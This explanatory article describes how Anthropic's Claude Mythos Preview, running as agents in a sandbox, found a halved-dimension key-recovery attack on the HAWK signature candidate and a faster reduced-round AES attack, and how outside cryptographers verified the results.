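# How Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview to find attacks on HAWK and reduced-round AES

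## Claude Mythos Preview, HAWK and AES

On 28 July 2026 the AI company Anthropic published two results in cryptanalysis, the study of how to break or weaken cryptographic algorithms. Its model Claude Mythos Preview found both, mostly without human direction and at a cost of roughly $100,000 each. One is a faster attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme then under evaluation as a future US standard. The other is an attack on a shortened version of the cipher AES-128 that is 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier one, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). Neither endangers a system in use. HAWK was only a candidate, and its designers withdrew it the day after publication. The AES attack works on only seven of the cipher's ten rounds.

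### The model

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 in *Project Glasswing* (2026), which introduced a programme for finding and fixing security flaws in important software. Anthropic attributed the general-purpose model's skill at security work to its ability to write code and reason. At launch, eleven outside organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, got access, along with more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. On 2 June, Anthropic opened the programme to about 150 more organisations with *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

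Anthropic had no plan to release the model generally, because it did not yet have safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs. So in July a cryptographer outside the programme could check the two attacks but could not rerun the model to see whether it would find them again. Anthropic has since released Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2, also only to vetted organisations, alongside the more widely available Claude Fable models, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

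The software bugs Anthropic reported in April included weaknesses in popular cryptography libraries, in their code for TLS (which protects web connections), SSH (which protects remote logins) and AES-GCM (a common way of using AES). An attacker could use them to forge certificates or decrypt private traffic. These weaknesses all came from mistakes in implementing sound algorithms, so developers could fix them by correcting the code and shipping an update. Libraries that implemented the same algorithms without the mistakes didn't need a fix.

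The July results concern the algorithms themselves. A flaw in an algorithm is present in every implementation, however careful, and patching the code cannot remove it. The designers have to change the algorithm, enlarge its keys or abandon it. Such flaws are also harder to see than bugs in a program, which often produce something visible, such as a crash or a login that should have failed. The only sign of a flaw in an algorithm may be a calculation showing that an attack takes fewer steps than everyone had thought.

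### What an attack costs

Cryptographers write the number of those steps as a power of two because keys consist of bits. An AES-128 key has 128 bits, so there are 2^128 possible keys, or about 3.4 × 10^38. An attacker with no better method can try them all, and cryptographers compare cleverer attacks against this "brute force" search. Adding one to the exponent doubles the work, so you can compare two attacks by subtracting their exponents.

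HAWK-256 is a deliberately small version of HAWK that its designers offered as a target for attackers. The new attack reduced the expected work of recovering a key from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of 2^26, or about 67 million. A machine performing a billion steps a second would need about 585 years for 2^64 steps and under five minutes for 2^38. Real steps take longer than that, but the attack is still feasible. In *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, Anthropic's technical paper on HAWK, Straznickas and Weis report recovering a HAWK-256 key in a few hours on a single server.

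A large speedup does not always make an attack practical. Cutting 2^128 operations by a factor of 67 million still leaves 2^102, which nobody can perform. Researchers publish such improvements anyway because they measure how far a design is from being broken in practice, and later attacks tend to build on earlier ones.

### Signatures, quantum computers and NIST

A digital signature lets anyone check who issued a message and whether anyone has altered it since. The signer uses a secret key to compute a signature for a particular message, and other people verify it with a linked public key, which she can share with anyone. A browser checks a signature when it opens a secure page to confirm that it has reached the real site. Signatures protect software and firmware updates in the same way.

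All of this depends on nobody being able to work out the secret key from the public key. An attack that does work it out is called a key recovery. The attack doesn't have to find the signer's own key, because any key that works equally well can be used to forge signatures.

If anyone built a large quantum computer, it would break the signature schemes that most of the internet uses today. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose standards much of the world's software follows, therefore began a public search for "post-quantum" algorithms in December 2016. Teams submit designs, other researchers try to break them, and NIST drops candidates round by round. NIST selected three signature schemes: CRYSTALS-Dilithium (now ML-DSA), Falcon and SPHINCS+. The first two depend on the difficulty of problems about structured lattices, which are regular grids of points with extra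 algebraic structure. SPHINCS+ does not, but NIST considered it too slow for some applications.

Much therefore depended on one family of mathematics. In 2022 NIST asked for more signature schemes and said it preferred designs that didn't use structured lattices (NIST, 2022). It would still consider a lattice scheme that significantly outperformed Dilithium and Falcon or added substantial security properties. Alagic, Bros and colleagues (2024) report in *Status Report on the First Round of the Additional Digital Signature Schemes* that NIST received 50 submissions by June 2023 and accepted 40 of them as complete. In October 2024 it kept 14. HAWK was the only one left of the seven lattice schemes among the original 40.

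On 14 May 2026, NIST narrowed the field again. NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026) lists HAWK, again the only lattice-based candidate. NIST expected the third round to last about two years and allowed the teams to submit revised specifications.

### What HAWK offered

HAWK had got this far because it was fast and compact. Its specification, *HAWK* (Bos, Bronchain and colleagues, 2025), defines two versions for use, HAWK-512 and HAWK-1024, along with the smaller HAWK-256. A HAWK-512 signature is 555 bytes and a public key is 1,024 bytes. A Falcon signature at its smaller setting is 666 bytes and the smallest ML-DSA signature is 2,420, according to *NIST Narrows the Field* (2026), a trade article on the selection. Signing or verifying with HAWK takes less than a tenth of a millisecond on an ordinary desktop computer, according to the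 designers' website, *Hawk*.

Another advantage of HAWK, mainly for small devices, is that it uses only whole numbers. Falcon's signing procedure uses floating-point arithmetic, which handles fractions, and cheap chips often have no hardware for it. HAWK-512 runs in 14 kibibytes of memory, or as little as 6 if the device doesn't have to generate its own keys, which is small enough for the processors in sensors and smart cards.

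HAWK's drawback is that it relies on a newer security assumption. Recovering a HAWK key means solving a version of the "lattice isomorphism problem", and Bos and colleagues themselves cautioned that using this problem in cryptography was relatively new, especially in the structured form HAWK needs. They also listed several recent papers with efficient solutions to the problem in related number systems, though not in the one HAWK uses. NIST shared their caution. In *Status Report on the Second Round of the Additional Digital Signature Schemes*, Moody, Alagic and colleagues (2026) kept HAWK in the process but encouraged more analysis of this problem.

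The point came up at once on pqc-forum, NIST's public mailing list for post-quantum cryptography. In the thread under NIST's *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026), John Preuß Mattsson pointed to the status report's remark that HAWK and one other candidate still needed "a more complete understanding of their relatively novel security assumptions". Daniel Apon replied that this sounded like work for the international research community, with NIST adjudicating. Anthropic published its attack less than eleven weeks later.

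### Lattices and the shortest vector

The corners of the squares on a sheet of graph paper form a lattice. If one corner is the origin, every other corner is a whole number of steps across and a whole number of steps up from it. The arrows (1, 0) and (0, 1) generate this lattice, meaning that adding and subtracting copies of them reaches every corner and no other point.

Many other pairs of arrows generate the same grid, and some make it hard to recognize. For example, the arrows (5, 8) and (3, 5) are about 9.4 and 5.8 units long and point in almost the same direction. Yet five copies of the first minus eight copies of the second give (1, 0), and five copies of the second minus three of the first give (0, 1), so the pair generates the grid of ordinary graph paper. The shortest vector problem is to find the shortest arrow between two different points of the grid, given only a long pair like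 this one.

The problem is easy in two dimensions, where it can be solved by repeatedly subtracting the shorter arrow from the longer. For example, (5, 8) minus (3, 5) is (2, 3), then (3, 5) minus (2, 3) is (1, 2), and three more subtractions leave the arrows (1, 0) and (0, 1). Nobody knows a comparable shortcut in hundreds of dimensions. The best general methods take time that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so each additional dimension multiplies the work. How long an attack takes therefore depends largely on the number of dimensions in which the attacker must find a shortest vector.

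HAWK's lattice is this same grid of whole numbers, extended to 1,024 dimensions for HAWK-512 and 2,048 for HAWK-1024. The signer's secret is a set of arrows that generates the grid. The public key gives the arrows' lengths and the angles between them, but not their coordinates. In the small example, the public information would be three numbers: 89 and 34, the squared lengths of (5, 8) and (3, 5), and 55, which fixes the angle between them. An attacker has to find arrows that fit those numbers. The pair (8, 5) and (5, 3), a mirror image of the original, also fits and would work just as well for the attacker. Anyone can find such a pair by trial in two dimensions with small whole numbers, but the designers believed this was infeasible in a thousand dimensions, and they calculated how difficult it would be.

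The best attack on HAWK-512 that Straznickas and Weis knew of required work on blocks of 452 dimensions at a time. They reduce this to shortest-vector problems in 257 dimensions. They measure the work in logic gates, the elementary operations of a computer chip. By their count, recovering a HAWK-512 key takes at most 2^108 gates, down from 2^150, and recovering a HAWK-1024 key takes at most 2^182, down from 2^288.

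Anthropic described the attack as cutting HAWK's key strength in half, but it is the dimension of the problem that roughly halves. The exponent for HAWK-512 drops by 42, a little over a quarter, which reduces the number of steps by a factor of about four trillion. Anthropic meant that the designers would have to double the size of the keys to get back the security they had claimed. Even the reduced number of steps is far beyond any computer, so no one could have used the attack to forge a HAWK-512 signature.

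At 2^108 gates, the attack puts HAWK-512 well below its designers' target, the lowest of NIST's five security levels. That level requires a scheme to be at least as hard to break as AES-128 is by brute force, which takes about 2^128 encryptions, each using a great many gates.

### AES, round by round

Unlike HAWK, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) is a symmetric cipher, in which the sender and receiver share one secret key that both encrypts and decrypts the data. NIST adopted AES in 2001, and it now protects much of the world's stored data and network traffic. It is also one of the algorithms people have tried hardest to break.

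AES scrambles each 16-byte block of data by repeating a short procedure called a round. Nasr and Carlini describe this procedure in *Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES via the Algebraic Structure of its S-box*, Anthropic's technical paper on the AES result. The cipher first replaces every byte with another according to a fixed table called the S-box. It then moves the bytes to new positions, mixes them in groups of four, and combines the block with material from the secret key. AES-128, the version with a 128-bit key, uses ten rounds, the last of which is slightly simpler.

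A single round hides little, because changing one byte of the input affects only four bytes of the output. The second round spreads the change to all 16, and each further round makes the connection between input, key and output harder to find. Each round also makes the cipher slower, so its designers have to choose how many to use. Cryptanalysts test that choice by attacking versions with fewer rounds. If the best attack on a ten-round cipher breaks seven rounds, the remaining three are its safety margin, though cryptanalysts may one day extend the attack to more rounds.

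The full cipher has held up very well. The best attacks on all ten rounds with a single unknown key beat brute force by only about two bits, which leaves a quarter of an impossible amount of work. Seven rounds have given way more, though slowly. Dunkelman, Keller and Shamir published the first attack on seven-round AES-128 that was faster than brute force in 2010, at a cost of 2^116. Derbez, Fouque and Jean reached 2^99 in 2013. With the same amount of data to work from, nobody improved on that for 13 years, until Nasr and Carlini put the cost of the new attack between 2^89.3 and 2^91.4, depending on how one counts. Subtracting the exponents gives a gain of 7.6 to 9.7 bits, which is where the factor of 200 to 800 comes from. (The unit here is one AES encryption, so these figures do not compare directly with the gate counts for HAWK.)

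All these seven-round attacks assume that the attacker can choose any messages, have them encrypted under the unknown key and study the results. Cryptographers call this the chosen-plaintext setting, a plaintext being a message before encryption. They assume this unusual level of access as a precaution, because a cipher that withstands such an attacker will also withstand one who only eavesdrops.

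The attack is impractical because it requires too many messages. Both the 2013 attack and the new one need 2^105 chosen plaintexts, about 4 × 10^31, all encrypted under the same key. A machine that encrypted a billion blocks a second would take more than a million billion years to supply them. The new method reduces only the attacker's own computation, which was already the smaller part of the work. The victim would have to perform at least ten thousand times as many encryptions as the attacker's computation now requires.

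## How the HAWK attack was found in about 60 hours

One Anthropic researcher worked on HAWK with Claude Mythos Preview over the course of a week. Anthropic says they needed about 60 hours to find, develop and verify the attack. The researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but not in lattices, and mostly gave the model advice on organising its work. Most of the mathematics came from the model and the papers it could read.

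The model ran in a harness, software that gives a model tools, memory and other agents to work with. The harness resembled Claude Code, Anthropic's product for programmers, in which the model reads and edits files, runs commands and uses the results to choose its next step. Several agents, or workers, ran at once and could message each other. They worked in a sandbox, a computing environment closed off from other systems. It contained Python and Sage, a free mathematics package with tools for number theory and lattices. The workers also had access to published cryptography papers.

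The workers could test their ideas using Python and Sage. HAWK's construction works at many sizes, so anyone can test a theory about its 1,024-dimensional lattice in 16 or 32 dimensions first, where the computation often takes seconds.

According to Anthropic, the model began with an extensive literature review, then found the attack through mathematical reasoning and computational experiments. It then wrote a program that carries out the whole attack and checks the result. The program later recovered real HAWK-256 keys. Anthropic doesn't say how long each stage took or how many workers there were. It released the model's chain of thought for the AES result but not for the HAWK attack, so the public account of how the idea arose is only a few paragraphs long. The technical paper explains the idea itself in detail.

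### What the literature already held

Much of the attack's method came from two earlier results, each written or co-written by one of HAWK's designers. Léo Ducas wrote one, and Ludo Pulles wrote the other with Daniël van Gent, a colleague at the Centrum Wiskunde & Informatica, a research institute in Amsterdam. Pulles and van Gent's 2025 paper, *HAWK: Having Automorphisms Weakens Key*, is about automorphisms, the symmetries that map a lattice onto itself.

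Graph paper has eight automorphisms that leave the origin in place: four rotations, including the one that moves nothing, and four reflections. In more dimensions, such an automorphism reorders the coordinates and can flip their signs. The number of these automorphisms for HAWK-512's 1,024-dimensional grid has almost 3,000 digits.

An attacker knows that all these symmetries exist, but she has only the public key and can't see the grid. She has to describe a symmetry by what it does to the arrows behind that key. In the earlier example, the arrows were (5, 8) and (3, 5), and the public numbers were 89, 34 and 55. A quarter turn sends (5, 8) to (−8, 5), which is 89 copies of (3, 5) minus 55 copies of (5, 8). Since 89 and 55 are public, anyone can write down this symmetry without knowing any coordinates. A reflection that swaps the two coordinates sends (5, 8) to (8, 5), which is 25 copies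 of (5, 8) minus 39 copies of (3, 5). The public key doesn't contain 25 or 39. An attacker could find them by trial in this small example, but not in a thousand dimensions.

Cryptographers call the symmetries that anyone can compute from a HAWK public key "trivial". HAWK-512 has 2,048 of them. The designers at first accounted for only half of these. In 2024 Luo and colleagues showed how to compute the others, and the HAWK team amended one of its security assumptions accordingly.

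Van Gent and Pulles worked out what an attacker could do with a single symmetry outside this trivial set. In the simplest case, the points that the symmetry leaves in place form a smaller lattice, with at most half the dimensions, and a short enough arrow in that lattice leads to the key. For example, the reflection above leaves only the points on the diagonal in place, so the attacker searches that line instead of the whole plane and finds its shortest arrow, (1, 1). The quarter turn, which is public, takes (1, 1) to (−1, 1). These two arrows add up to (0, 2), and half of that is (0, 1), one of the arrows that generate graph paper.

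By Van Gent and Pulles's formula, an attacker with such a symmetry could attack HAWK-512 using blocks of 257 dimensions, compared with the designers' estimate of 452 for an attacker without one. Van Gent and Pulles concluded that the symmetry would halve the number of bits of security, but they didn't have one, and they wrote that their work did not affect HAWK's security. They took their result as evidence that extra symmetries are hard to find, since otherwise HAWK would be much easier to break than anyone believed. They also acknowledged that HAWK's underlying problem might be easier than people assumed.

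All of this was easy to find. The paper appeared in a journal in June 2025, and Pulles presented it that September at NIST's conference on post-quantum standards.

Ducas's 2023 method applies when an attacker already knows that a lattice is a disguised copy of the ordinary grid. It uncovers the grid using a solver for the shortest vector problem that has to handle only about half the lattice's dimensions. Straznickas and Weis point out that this alone did not threaten HAWK-512. The HAWK-512 lattice has 1,024 dimensions, so the solver would have to handle half of them plus one, or 513, and the designers had already assumed that attackers would need only 452. To benefit from Ducas's method, an attacker first needed a smaller lattice to use it on.

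### Flipping every second coordinate

The new attack gets that smaller lattice from a symmetry of the numbers used to write HAWK's keys. HAWK-512 has 1,024 coordinates in two groups of 512, and HAWK treats each group as one number of the form a + bζ + cζ² + …, going up to the 511th power of ζ (zeta). The symbol ζ is like the i of complex numbers, except that it gives −1 when raised to the power 512 instead of when squared. Writing keys with these numbers keeps them small, because a secret key is a table of only four such numbers, while an unstructured lattice of the same size would need a table of about a million ordinary numbers.

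Complex conjugation replaces i with −i everywhere, which turns any true equation between complex numbers into another true equation. HAWK's numbers have a conjugation too, but they also allow a different operation, which replaces ζ with −ζ. This changes the sign of only the odd powers of ζ, so 3 + 5ζ + 2ζ² + 7ζ³ becomes 3 − 5ζ + 2ζ² − 7ζ³. On the grid, the operation flips the sign of every second coordinate.

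This is the kind of extra symmetry that van Gent and Pulles lacked. It leaves half of the 1,024 coordinates unchanged, so the points it doesn't move form a 512-dimensional grid.

Anyone who works with these number systems knows that the operation exists, but earlier attacks on HAWK's problem had used conjugation instead. Straznickas and Weis cite a 2002 paper in which Gentry and Szydlo proposed extending their method only to cases involving conjugation, and they know of no later work on the problem that used a different symmetry of this type. Conjugation had helped other researchers solve versions of the problem in related number systems, but NIST wrote in its second-round status report that those techniques "currently appear inapplicable" to the number system HAWK uses.

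The hard part is describing the sign flip in terms of the public key, without seeing any coordinates. In the small example, this meant finding 25 and −39. In HAWK, it means finding a table of four numbers that turns the secret key into its sign-flipped version. An attacker can't calculate this table directly without the secret key, but she can write down two conditions it must satisfy from the public key.

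The tables that satisfy both conditions form their own lattice. For HAWK-512 it has 512 dimensions, half as many as the original, and the table the attacker wants is one of its 514 shortest vectors. The lattice is nearly an ordinary grid, but its spacing is about 1.4 times as wide in 255 directions as in the other 257. Straznickas and Weis prove that Ducas's method, with a solver for 257 dimensions, still works on a lattice of this shape. Once the attacker has the symmetry, van Gent and Pulles's procedure gives her another 512-dimensional lattice, which is an exact copy of the ordinary grid. Ducas's method, again with a solver for 257 dimensions, then yields a key that works as well as the signer's.

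So finding the missing symmetry requires a solver of the same size as the one van Gent and Pulles had expected an attacker to need to exploit it. If the symmetry had been much harder to find than to use, HAWK would have lost little security.

Conjugation would have worked less well. When Straznickas and Weis tried the same construction with it, one of the two conditions became much weaker, and the lattice had 768 dimensions instead of 512. They estimate that this attack would need blocks about 0.72 times as large as the designers had assumed. It would still have improved on the best known attack, but by much less.

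According to Anthropic, two workers discovered the key idea together. Both started looking into it, but one soon dropped it as infeasible. The other continued and found a way to make it work. They kept exchanging messages until both concluded the attack was effective.

Anthropic doesn't say what the first worker's objection was, but the approach looks hopeless in at least one place. One of the two conditions follows directly from the fact that flipping the signs twice changes nothing, so it is the natural place to start. But that condition alone has endless solutions, and the attacker learns nothing about the key from it. It narrows the search to a manageable lattice only when combined with the other condition. A worker could easily have given up before combining them, but it is only a guess that this one did.

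A lone agent that made the same mistake might never have returned to the idea, which is a reasonable argument for running several agents at once. But this is one case, and Anthropic published no single-agent run for comparison.

### What the attack costs

Straznickas and Weis compare the old and new attacks by counting the logic gates needed to run the shortest-vector solver once and those needed for the whole key recovery.

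| Version | Dimensions the solver must handle | Gates for one run of the solver | Gates for the whole attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | 211 → 129 | 2^74 → 2^52 | no total given |
| HAWK-512 | 452 → 257 | 2^141 → 2^86 | 2^150 → at most 2^108 |
| HAWK-1024 | 940 → 513 | 2^278 → 2^158 | 2^288 → at most 2^182 |

For HAWK-512, the computation needed falls by a factor of 2^55 for one run of the solver, but by only 2^42 for the whole attack, because the two estimates assume different numbers of runs. HAWK's designers wanted a cautious estimate of their scheme's security, so they assumed an attacker would need at least 512 runs. Straznickas and Weis wanted a figure they could prove, so they allowed almost four million runs for their attack.

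They also use the designers' own methods to make a less strict estimate, which puts the attack at about 2^81 gates for HAWK-512 and 2^147 for HAWK-1024. Anthropic described the attack as halving HAWK's key strength, and these exponents, which are close to half the original ones, fit that description much better than the proven figures do. If the estimate is right, HAWK-512 also has a much smaller security margin than 2^108 suggests. None of these figures includes the work of moving data in and out of memory, and Straznickas and Weis did not try to recover a HAWK-512 key.

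Anthropic's post gives the improvement for HAWK-256 as 2^64 to 2^38, while the technical paper gives 2^62 to 2^38, and only for a single run of the solver. The paper's numbers come from a common rule of thumb in which each dimension adds 0.292 to the exponent, so 211 dimensions give about 62 and 129 give about 38. Neither document explains the 64. By the rule of thumb, the solver's computation falls by a factor of about 17 million. The post's figures imply a factor of 67 million, and the gate counts in the table imply about four million.

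### Why larger keys would still work

The attack converts a HAWK public key into shortest-vector problems quickly, in polynomial time. Solving those problems is the slow part. By the same rule of thumb, the work doubles with every three or four dimensions added. Halving the dimension greatly reduces the work at any particular size, but the work still grows exponentially.

This means the designers could have repaired HAWK by making it bigger. Even after the attack, Straznickas and Weis's bound for HAWK-1024 is 2^182 gates, more than the 2^150 the designers had claimed for HAWK-512. Making a scheme bigger does not repair it after a polynomial-time attack. One such attack broke SIKE, a candidate in NIST's earlier competition, in an hour on a laptop.

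Bigger keys would have cost HAWK its main attraction, however. Doubling the length of its signatures would make them about two-thirds longer than Falcon's.

Changing the number system would not have fully protected HAWK. The full attack fails in systems where the number of steps ζ takes to return to 1 is a power of an odd prime, or twice such a power, because these systems have no counterpart to the sign flip. But the weaker version based on conjugation still applies to them and would reduce the block size by more than a quarter. Straznickas and Weis expect many of the remaining systems to be vulnerable to the full attack.

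They also report a failed attempt to halve the dimension a second time. They leave open whether some other feature of HAWK would allow a further reduction.

Falcon uses the same number system as HAWK, so the sign flip exists there too, but it doesn't help an attacker, for two reasons. First, one of the attack's two conditions depends on the lengths and angles of the secret arrows, which a HAWK public key lists and a Falcon public key doesn't. The attacker therefore can't write that condition down for Falcon, and without it the lattice is as large as the one she started with. Second, the attacker's target is so short in HAWK because the determinant, a quantity computed from the four entries of the secret table, is always 1. In Falcon the determinant is 12,289, and the corresponding vector is too long to stand out.

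Anthropic adds that the attack does not affect NIST's other signature candidates or lattice cryptography in general. In *Beyond LWE*, an outside survey, Fernandez (2026) writes that the attack exploits the algebraic structure HAWK adds to the lattice isomorphism problem, not the problem itself.

### How new the attack was

Cryptographers close to HAWK recognised most of the attack. In the workshop slides *On AI & Cryptanalysis*, Saarinen (2026) called its components "familiar ingredients" and judged that HAWK's designers already knew most of them well. In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), Van Gent thought in hindsight that only one modest step had been missing. Ducas added that three or four earlier attacks by other researchers had come very close. He thought the last step is often easier than the ones before it, because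 by then "you know where you want to go".

Mathematically, the model finished a line of research that people had started. Van Gent and Pulles had already said precisely what an attacker needed, shown how to turn it into a key and worked out how large a solver that would take. Ducas had provided the method for halving the dimension, and the sign flip is elementary.

But it is easier to call this "modest" in hindsight. Ducas and Pulles, who helped create both of the main tools, also helped design HAWK, so they had strong reason to check whether anyone could combine the tools. Van Gent and Pulles had made their paper public about a year before Anthropic sent the attack to the HAWK team in June 2026, and in it they took their own result as evidence that such a symmetry would be hard to find.

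Other cryptographers were also looking for attacks. Nelson, Limbrey and colleagues (2026) proposed a different one that June in *Cryptanalysis of HAWK*, and their co-author Cong Ling later wrote on pqc-forum that AI had outpaced them. Many well-qualified people missed the step, which suggests it wasn't obvious.

After noticing the sign flip, someone still had to find the two conditions and see that together they define a lattice half the size of the original. It was also unclear whether Ducas's method would work on that lattice. His proof fails there because it relies on every direction having the same spacing. Straznickas and Weis replace it with a new proof that builds on work by Bambury and Nguyen. Recovering HAWK-256 keys didn't depend on the new proof, but the guarantees on how much computation the attack needs for the larger versions do.

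Leiden University also reports that a human reached similar results later the same week, and presents this as support for Ducas's view. It would be strong support if that person had worked independently, but the university does not name the person or say whether they had seen Anthropic's paper, so it's hard to tell how strong the support is.

Straznickas and Weis, who wrote up the attack, found it difficult to decide how much credit each earlier author deserved. They thank Thomas Pornin and the rest of the HAWK team for feedback on attributing some of the attack's components, and remark that AI-assisted work makes proper attribution harder.

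## How the HAWK attack was checked

The evidence for the HAWK attack is a written proof, a program that recovers keys, and review by people outside Anthropic. The proof covers every size of HAWK, but readers must follow the mathematics to check it. Anyone can see whether the program works without understanding how, though Anthropic did not run it on anything larger than HAWK-256. The outside reviewers included HAWK's designers, who were well placed to catch errors that a researcher with no background in lattices might miss.

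### What the proof covers

Straznickas and Weis prove that the attack finds a working key for every HAWK public key of any size. The proof relies on no unproven assumptions, and the attack is deterministic. It requires only a solver for the shortest vector problem in about half as many dimensions as HAWK's designers had planned for.

The proof covers every key, even though the lattice the attacker searches is different for each one. Straznickas and Weis first work out the lattice for the simplest possible key, whose arrows are the grid's own directions. They solve the attack's two conditions by hand for this key, which gives them the number of dimensions, the length of the shortest vectors and how many of them there are. They then show that a change of coordinates turns any other key's lattice into this one without altering any lengths. An attacker can't make this change, because it uses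 the secret key, but the proof only requires that it exists. So no HAWK key resists the attack better than another, and the designers could not have prevented the attack by generating keys differently.

Figures such as 2^108 gates for HAWK-512 combine a proven limit on the number of solver runs with an estimate, from earlier research, of the number of gates each run needs. The theorem doesn't cover the solver's running time, so it doesn't depend on that estimate.

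Anthropic also released a script that tests the main intermediate claims on random keys for very small versions of HAWK, up to HAWK-32. It lists every shortest vector and confirms that the lattice has the predicted shape. These tests would probably reveal a wrong formula, but they don't prove the claims in general.

### Recovering HAWK-256 keys

The attack program is in Anthropic's public code repository, *cryptography-research-demo*. Straznickas and Weis ran it on two HAWK-256 public keys they made with HAWK's official key generator, and every attempt succeeded. They attacked one key twice, in independent runs, and got two different secret keys that both worked.

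Different answers are normal because 524,288 secret keys fit each HAWK-256 public key, and any one of them is enough to forge signatures. According to The Hacker News, the program produces a 592-byte key that can sign the same messages as the original key, but it doesn't recover the 96-byte seed behind the original.

As its last step, the program signs a message with the recovered key and gives the signature to HAWK's official verifier. The verifier accepted the signatures from both runs on the key that was attacked twice.

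The official software matters because Claude Mythos Preview built the tools for checking its own attack. If the model had misunderstood how HAWK makes keys, it could have written a key generator with the same mistake and then broken keys that no real signer would have. HAWK's designers wrote the official generator and verifier without knowing about the attack, so such a mistake would probably have caused the key recovery to fail or the verifier to reject the signature.

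The Hacker News gives the expected time for a HAWK-256 recovery as about three hours and 42 minutes on a server with 96 processor cores. That is about 355 hours of work for a single core, and most of it goes into one search for short vectors. Straznickas and Weis also timed the program on smaller versions:

| Version | Dimensions in the theorem | Time to recover a key | Processor cores |
|---|---|---|---|
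| HAWK-16 | 9 | 0.7 seconds | 1 |
| HAWK-32 | 17 | 1.4 seconds | 1 |
| HAWK-64 | 33 | 19 seconds | 1 |
| HAWK-128 | 65 | 8.6 minutes | 1 |
| HAWK-256 | 129 | about 3 hours 42 minutes | 96 |

The four smaller versions use synthetic keys from a generator that Anthropic rewrote, not from the official one, so these versions are weaker evidence about HAWK itself. They mainly show that the method works from start to finish at several sizes, and how quickly the work grows as the size increases.

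Straznickas and Weis did not attempt HAWK-512. By their gate counts, one run of the solver takes 2^34 (about 17 billion) times as much computation for HAWK-512 as for HAWK-256. If running time grew at the same rate, the server that recovers a HAWK-256 key in an afternoon would need roughly seven million years to recover a HAWK-512 key. Nobody can run the attack on the versions meant for use, so the evidence for those has to come from the proof and the estimates of the computation required.

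### Where the program departs from the proof

In the program, Straznickas and Weis replaced the theorem's guaranteed solvers with faster heuristic ones. These work well in practice, but nobody has proved that they always succeed. The largest search in the HAWK-256 attack covered 118 dimensions instead of the theorem's 129.

They also took two shortcuts after that search. The theorem's method collects all 258 shortest vectors of the lattice and picks out the two that lead to the key. The program needs only two of the 258, as long as one isn't the other reversed. If neither leads to the key, the program uses them to define a smaller lattice in which the vectors that do are the shortest. Straznickas and Weis prove that this smaller lattice has the property they need, though the program still searches it heuristically.

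The other shortcut replaces the final step, where the theorem's method solves a 256-dimensional grid all at once. The program instead turns the problem into a key for a half-size version of HAWK, attacks that key the same way, and repeats until the key is tiny. Straznickas and Weis do not claim a proof for this shortcut.

The proof and the successful runs both depend on the attack's central idea, that anyone can compute from the public key a half-size lattice whose shortest vectors include the missing symmetry. The runs support this idea because the program couldn't have found the symmetry in the lattice if it weren't there. However, they don't confirm every line of the proof, and the proof doesn't guarantee that the program will always finish.

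### Why a working key is easy to trust

A heuristic can make the program fail, but it can't make a wrong key correct. The day after publication, the cryptographer Matthew Green wrote on his blog, Cryptography Engineering, that models are good at producing real results but even better at producing ones "that look real but are misleading" (*Some notes about Anthropic's new results*, 2026). He said people therefore have to spend a lot of time checking them, but he considered the HAWK attack an exception because Anthropic could send people the code and let them see whether it recovers keys and signs messages.

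Checking a signature takes a fraction of a millisecond, and the result doesn't depend on where the key came from. A sceptic can generate a fresh HAWK-256 key, give the attack program only the public half and choose a message for it to sign. If the official verifier accepts the signature, the attack worked, regardless of whether a person or a language model devised it. The AES attack was much harder to check because nobody can run it in full.

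The running time is also evidence. The program finishes in a few hours. By Straznickas and Weis's gate counts, one solver run in the best earlier attack on HAWK-256 needs about four million times as much computation, which would take well over a thousand years on the same server. Even if those counts are off by a factor of a thousand, the program must be using a much better method.

Anthropic made both of the keys it attacked in its own demonstration, so it had their secret halves, and outsiders can't rule out from the results alone that the program had access to them. There is no sign that it did. Anyone can settle the question by using the released program to generate and attack a new key.

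The attack that Nelson and colleagues proposed in June 2026 shows what can go wrong without such a demonstration. They argued that an attacker could recover HAWK keys in polynomial time, which would have been far worse for HAWK than Anthropic's result. But their argument depended on four heuristic assumptions they had not tested, so they did not claim to have broken HAWK.

Saarinen tried to implement the attack with help from the models Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The attack makes random attempts until one succeeds, so its practicality depends on how quickly the success rate falls as HAWK gets bigger. After two days and perhaps a few hundred prompts, he had a model of much of the attack. At size 8, 17 of 2,467 attempts succeeded. At size 16, none of 51 did. The size 16 result means little on its own, because 51 attempts would probably all have failed even at the size 8 success rate.

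A number that governs how many attempts the attack needs was more telling. It grew about 360-fold between sizes 8 and 16, while Nelson and colleagues' estimate allowed the number of attempts to grow about eightfold when the size doubles. Saarinen traced the problem to the fourth assumption and concluded that the attack does not run in polynomial time. Cong Ling, one of Nelson's co-authors, later acknowledged on pqc-forum that one of the assumptions was invalid.

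Nelson and colleagues' paper was written by human specialists, and Saarinen used AI to find the flaw in it. A running program would have exposed the flaw no matter who wrote the paper.

Saarinen argued on pqc-forum that AI-assisted cryptanalysis should always come with machine-checkable proofs or working demonstrations on scaled-down targets, as Ivezic (2026) reports in *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption*. The HAWK-256 program is such a demonstration. In the same discussion, the cryptographer Daniel Apon called for a community standard for judging such claims, because reviewers would otherwise get more claims than they could handle. He suggested modelling it on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's list of ten signs that a claimed mathematical breakthrough is wrong.

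### What outside reviewers confirmed

HAWK's designers received the attack in June and gave it its most important outside review. In their paper, Straznickas and Weis thank Thomas Pornin, one of the designers, and the rest of the HAWK team for reviewing the work. Anthropic also thanked the team for helping to verify the result in its announcement on pqc-forum. The Hacker News pointed out that Anthropic didn't say in the announcement whether the team had checked the proof, run the program or both.

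When the designers withdrew HAWK the next day, they said they had confirmed that the attack roughly halves the block size needed to recover an equivalent key. A successful run on HAWK-256 would not establish this for the larger versions, so they had probably examined the mathematics as well.

HAWK's designers, including Ducas and Pulles, confirmed the attack. Few people were better qualified to check it, and they had good reason to look for a mistake, since finding one might have saved their scheme. Their confirmation is the best outside evidence that the attack applies to HAWK-512 and HAWK-1024.

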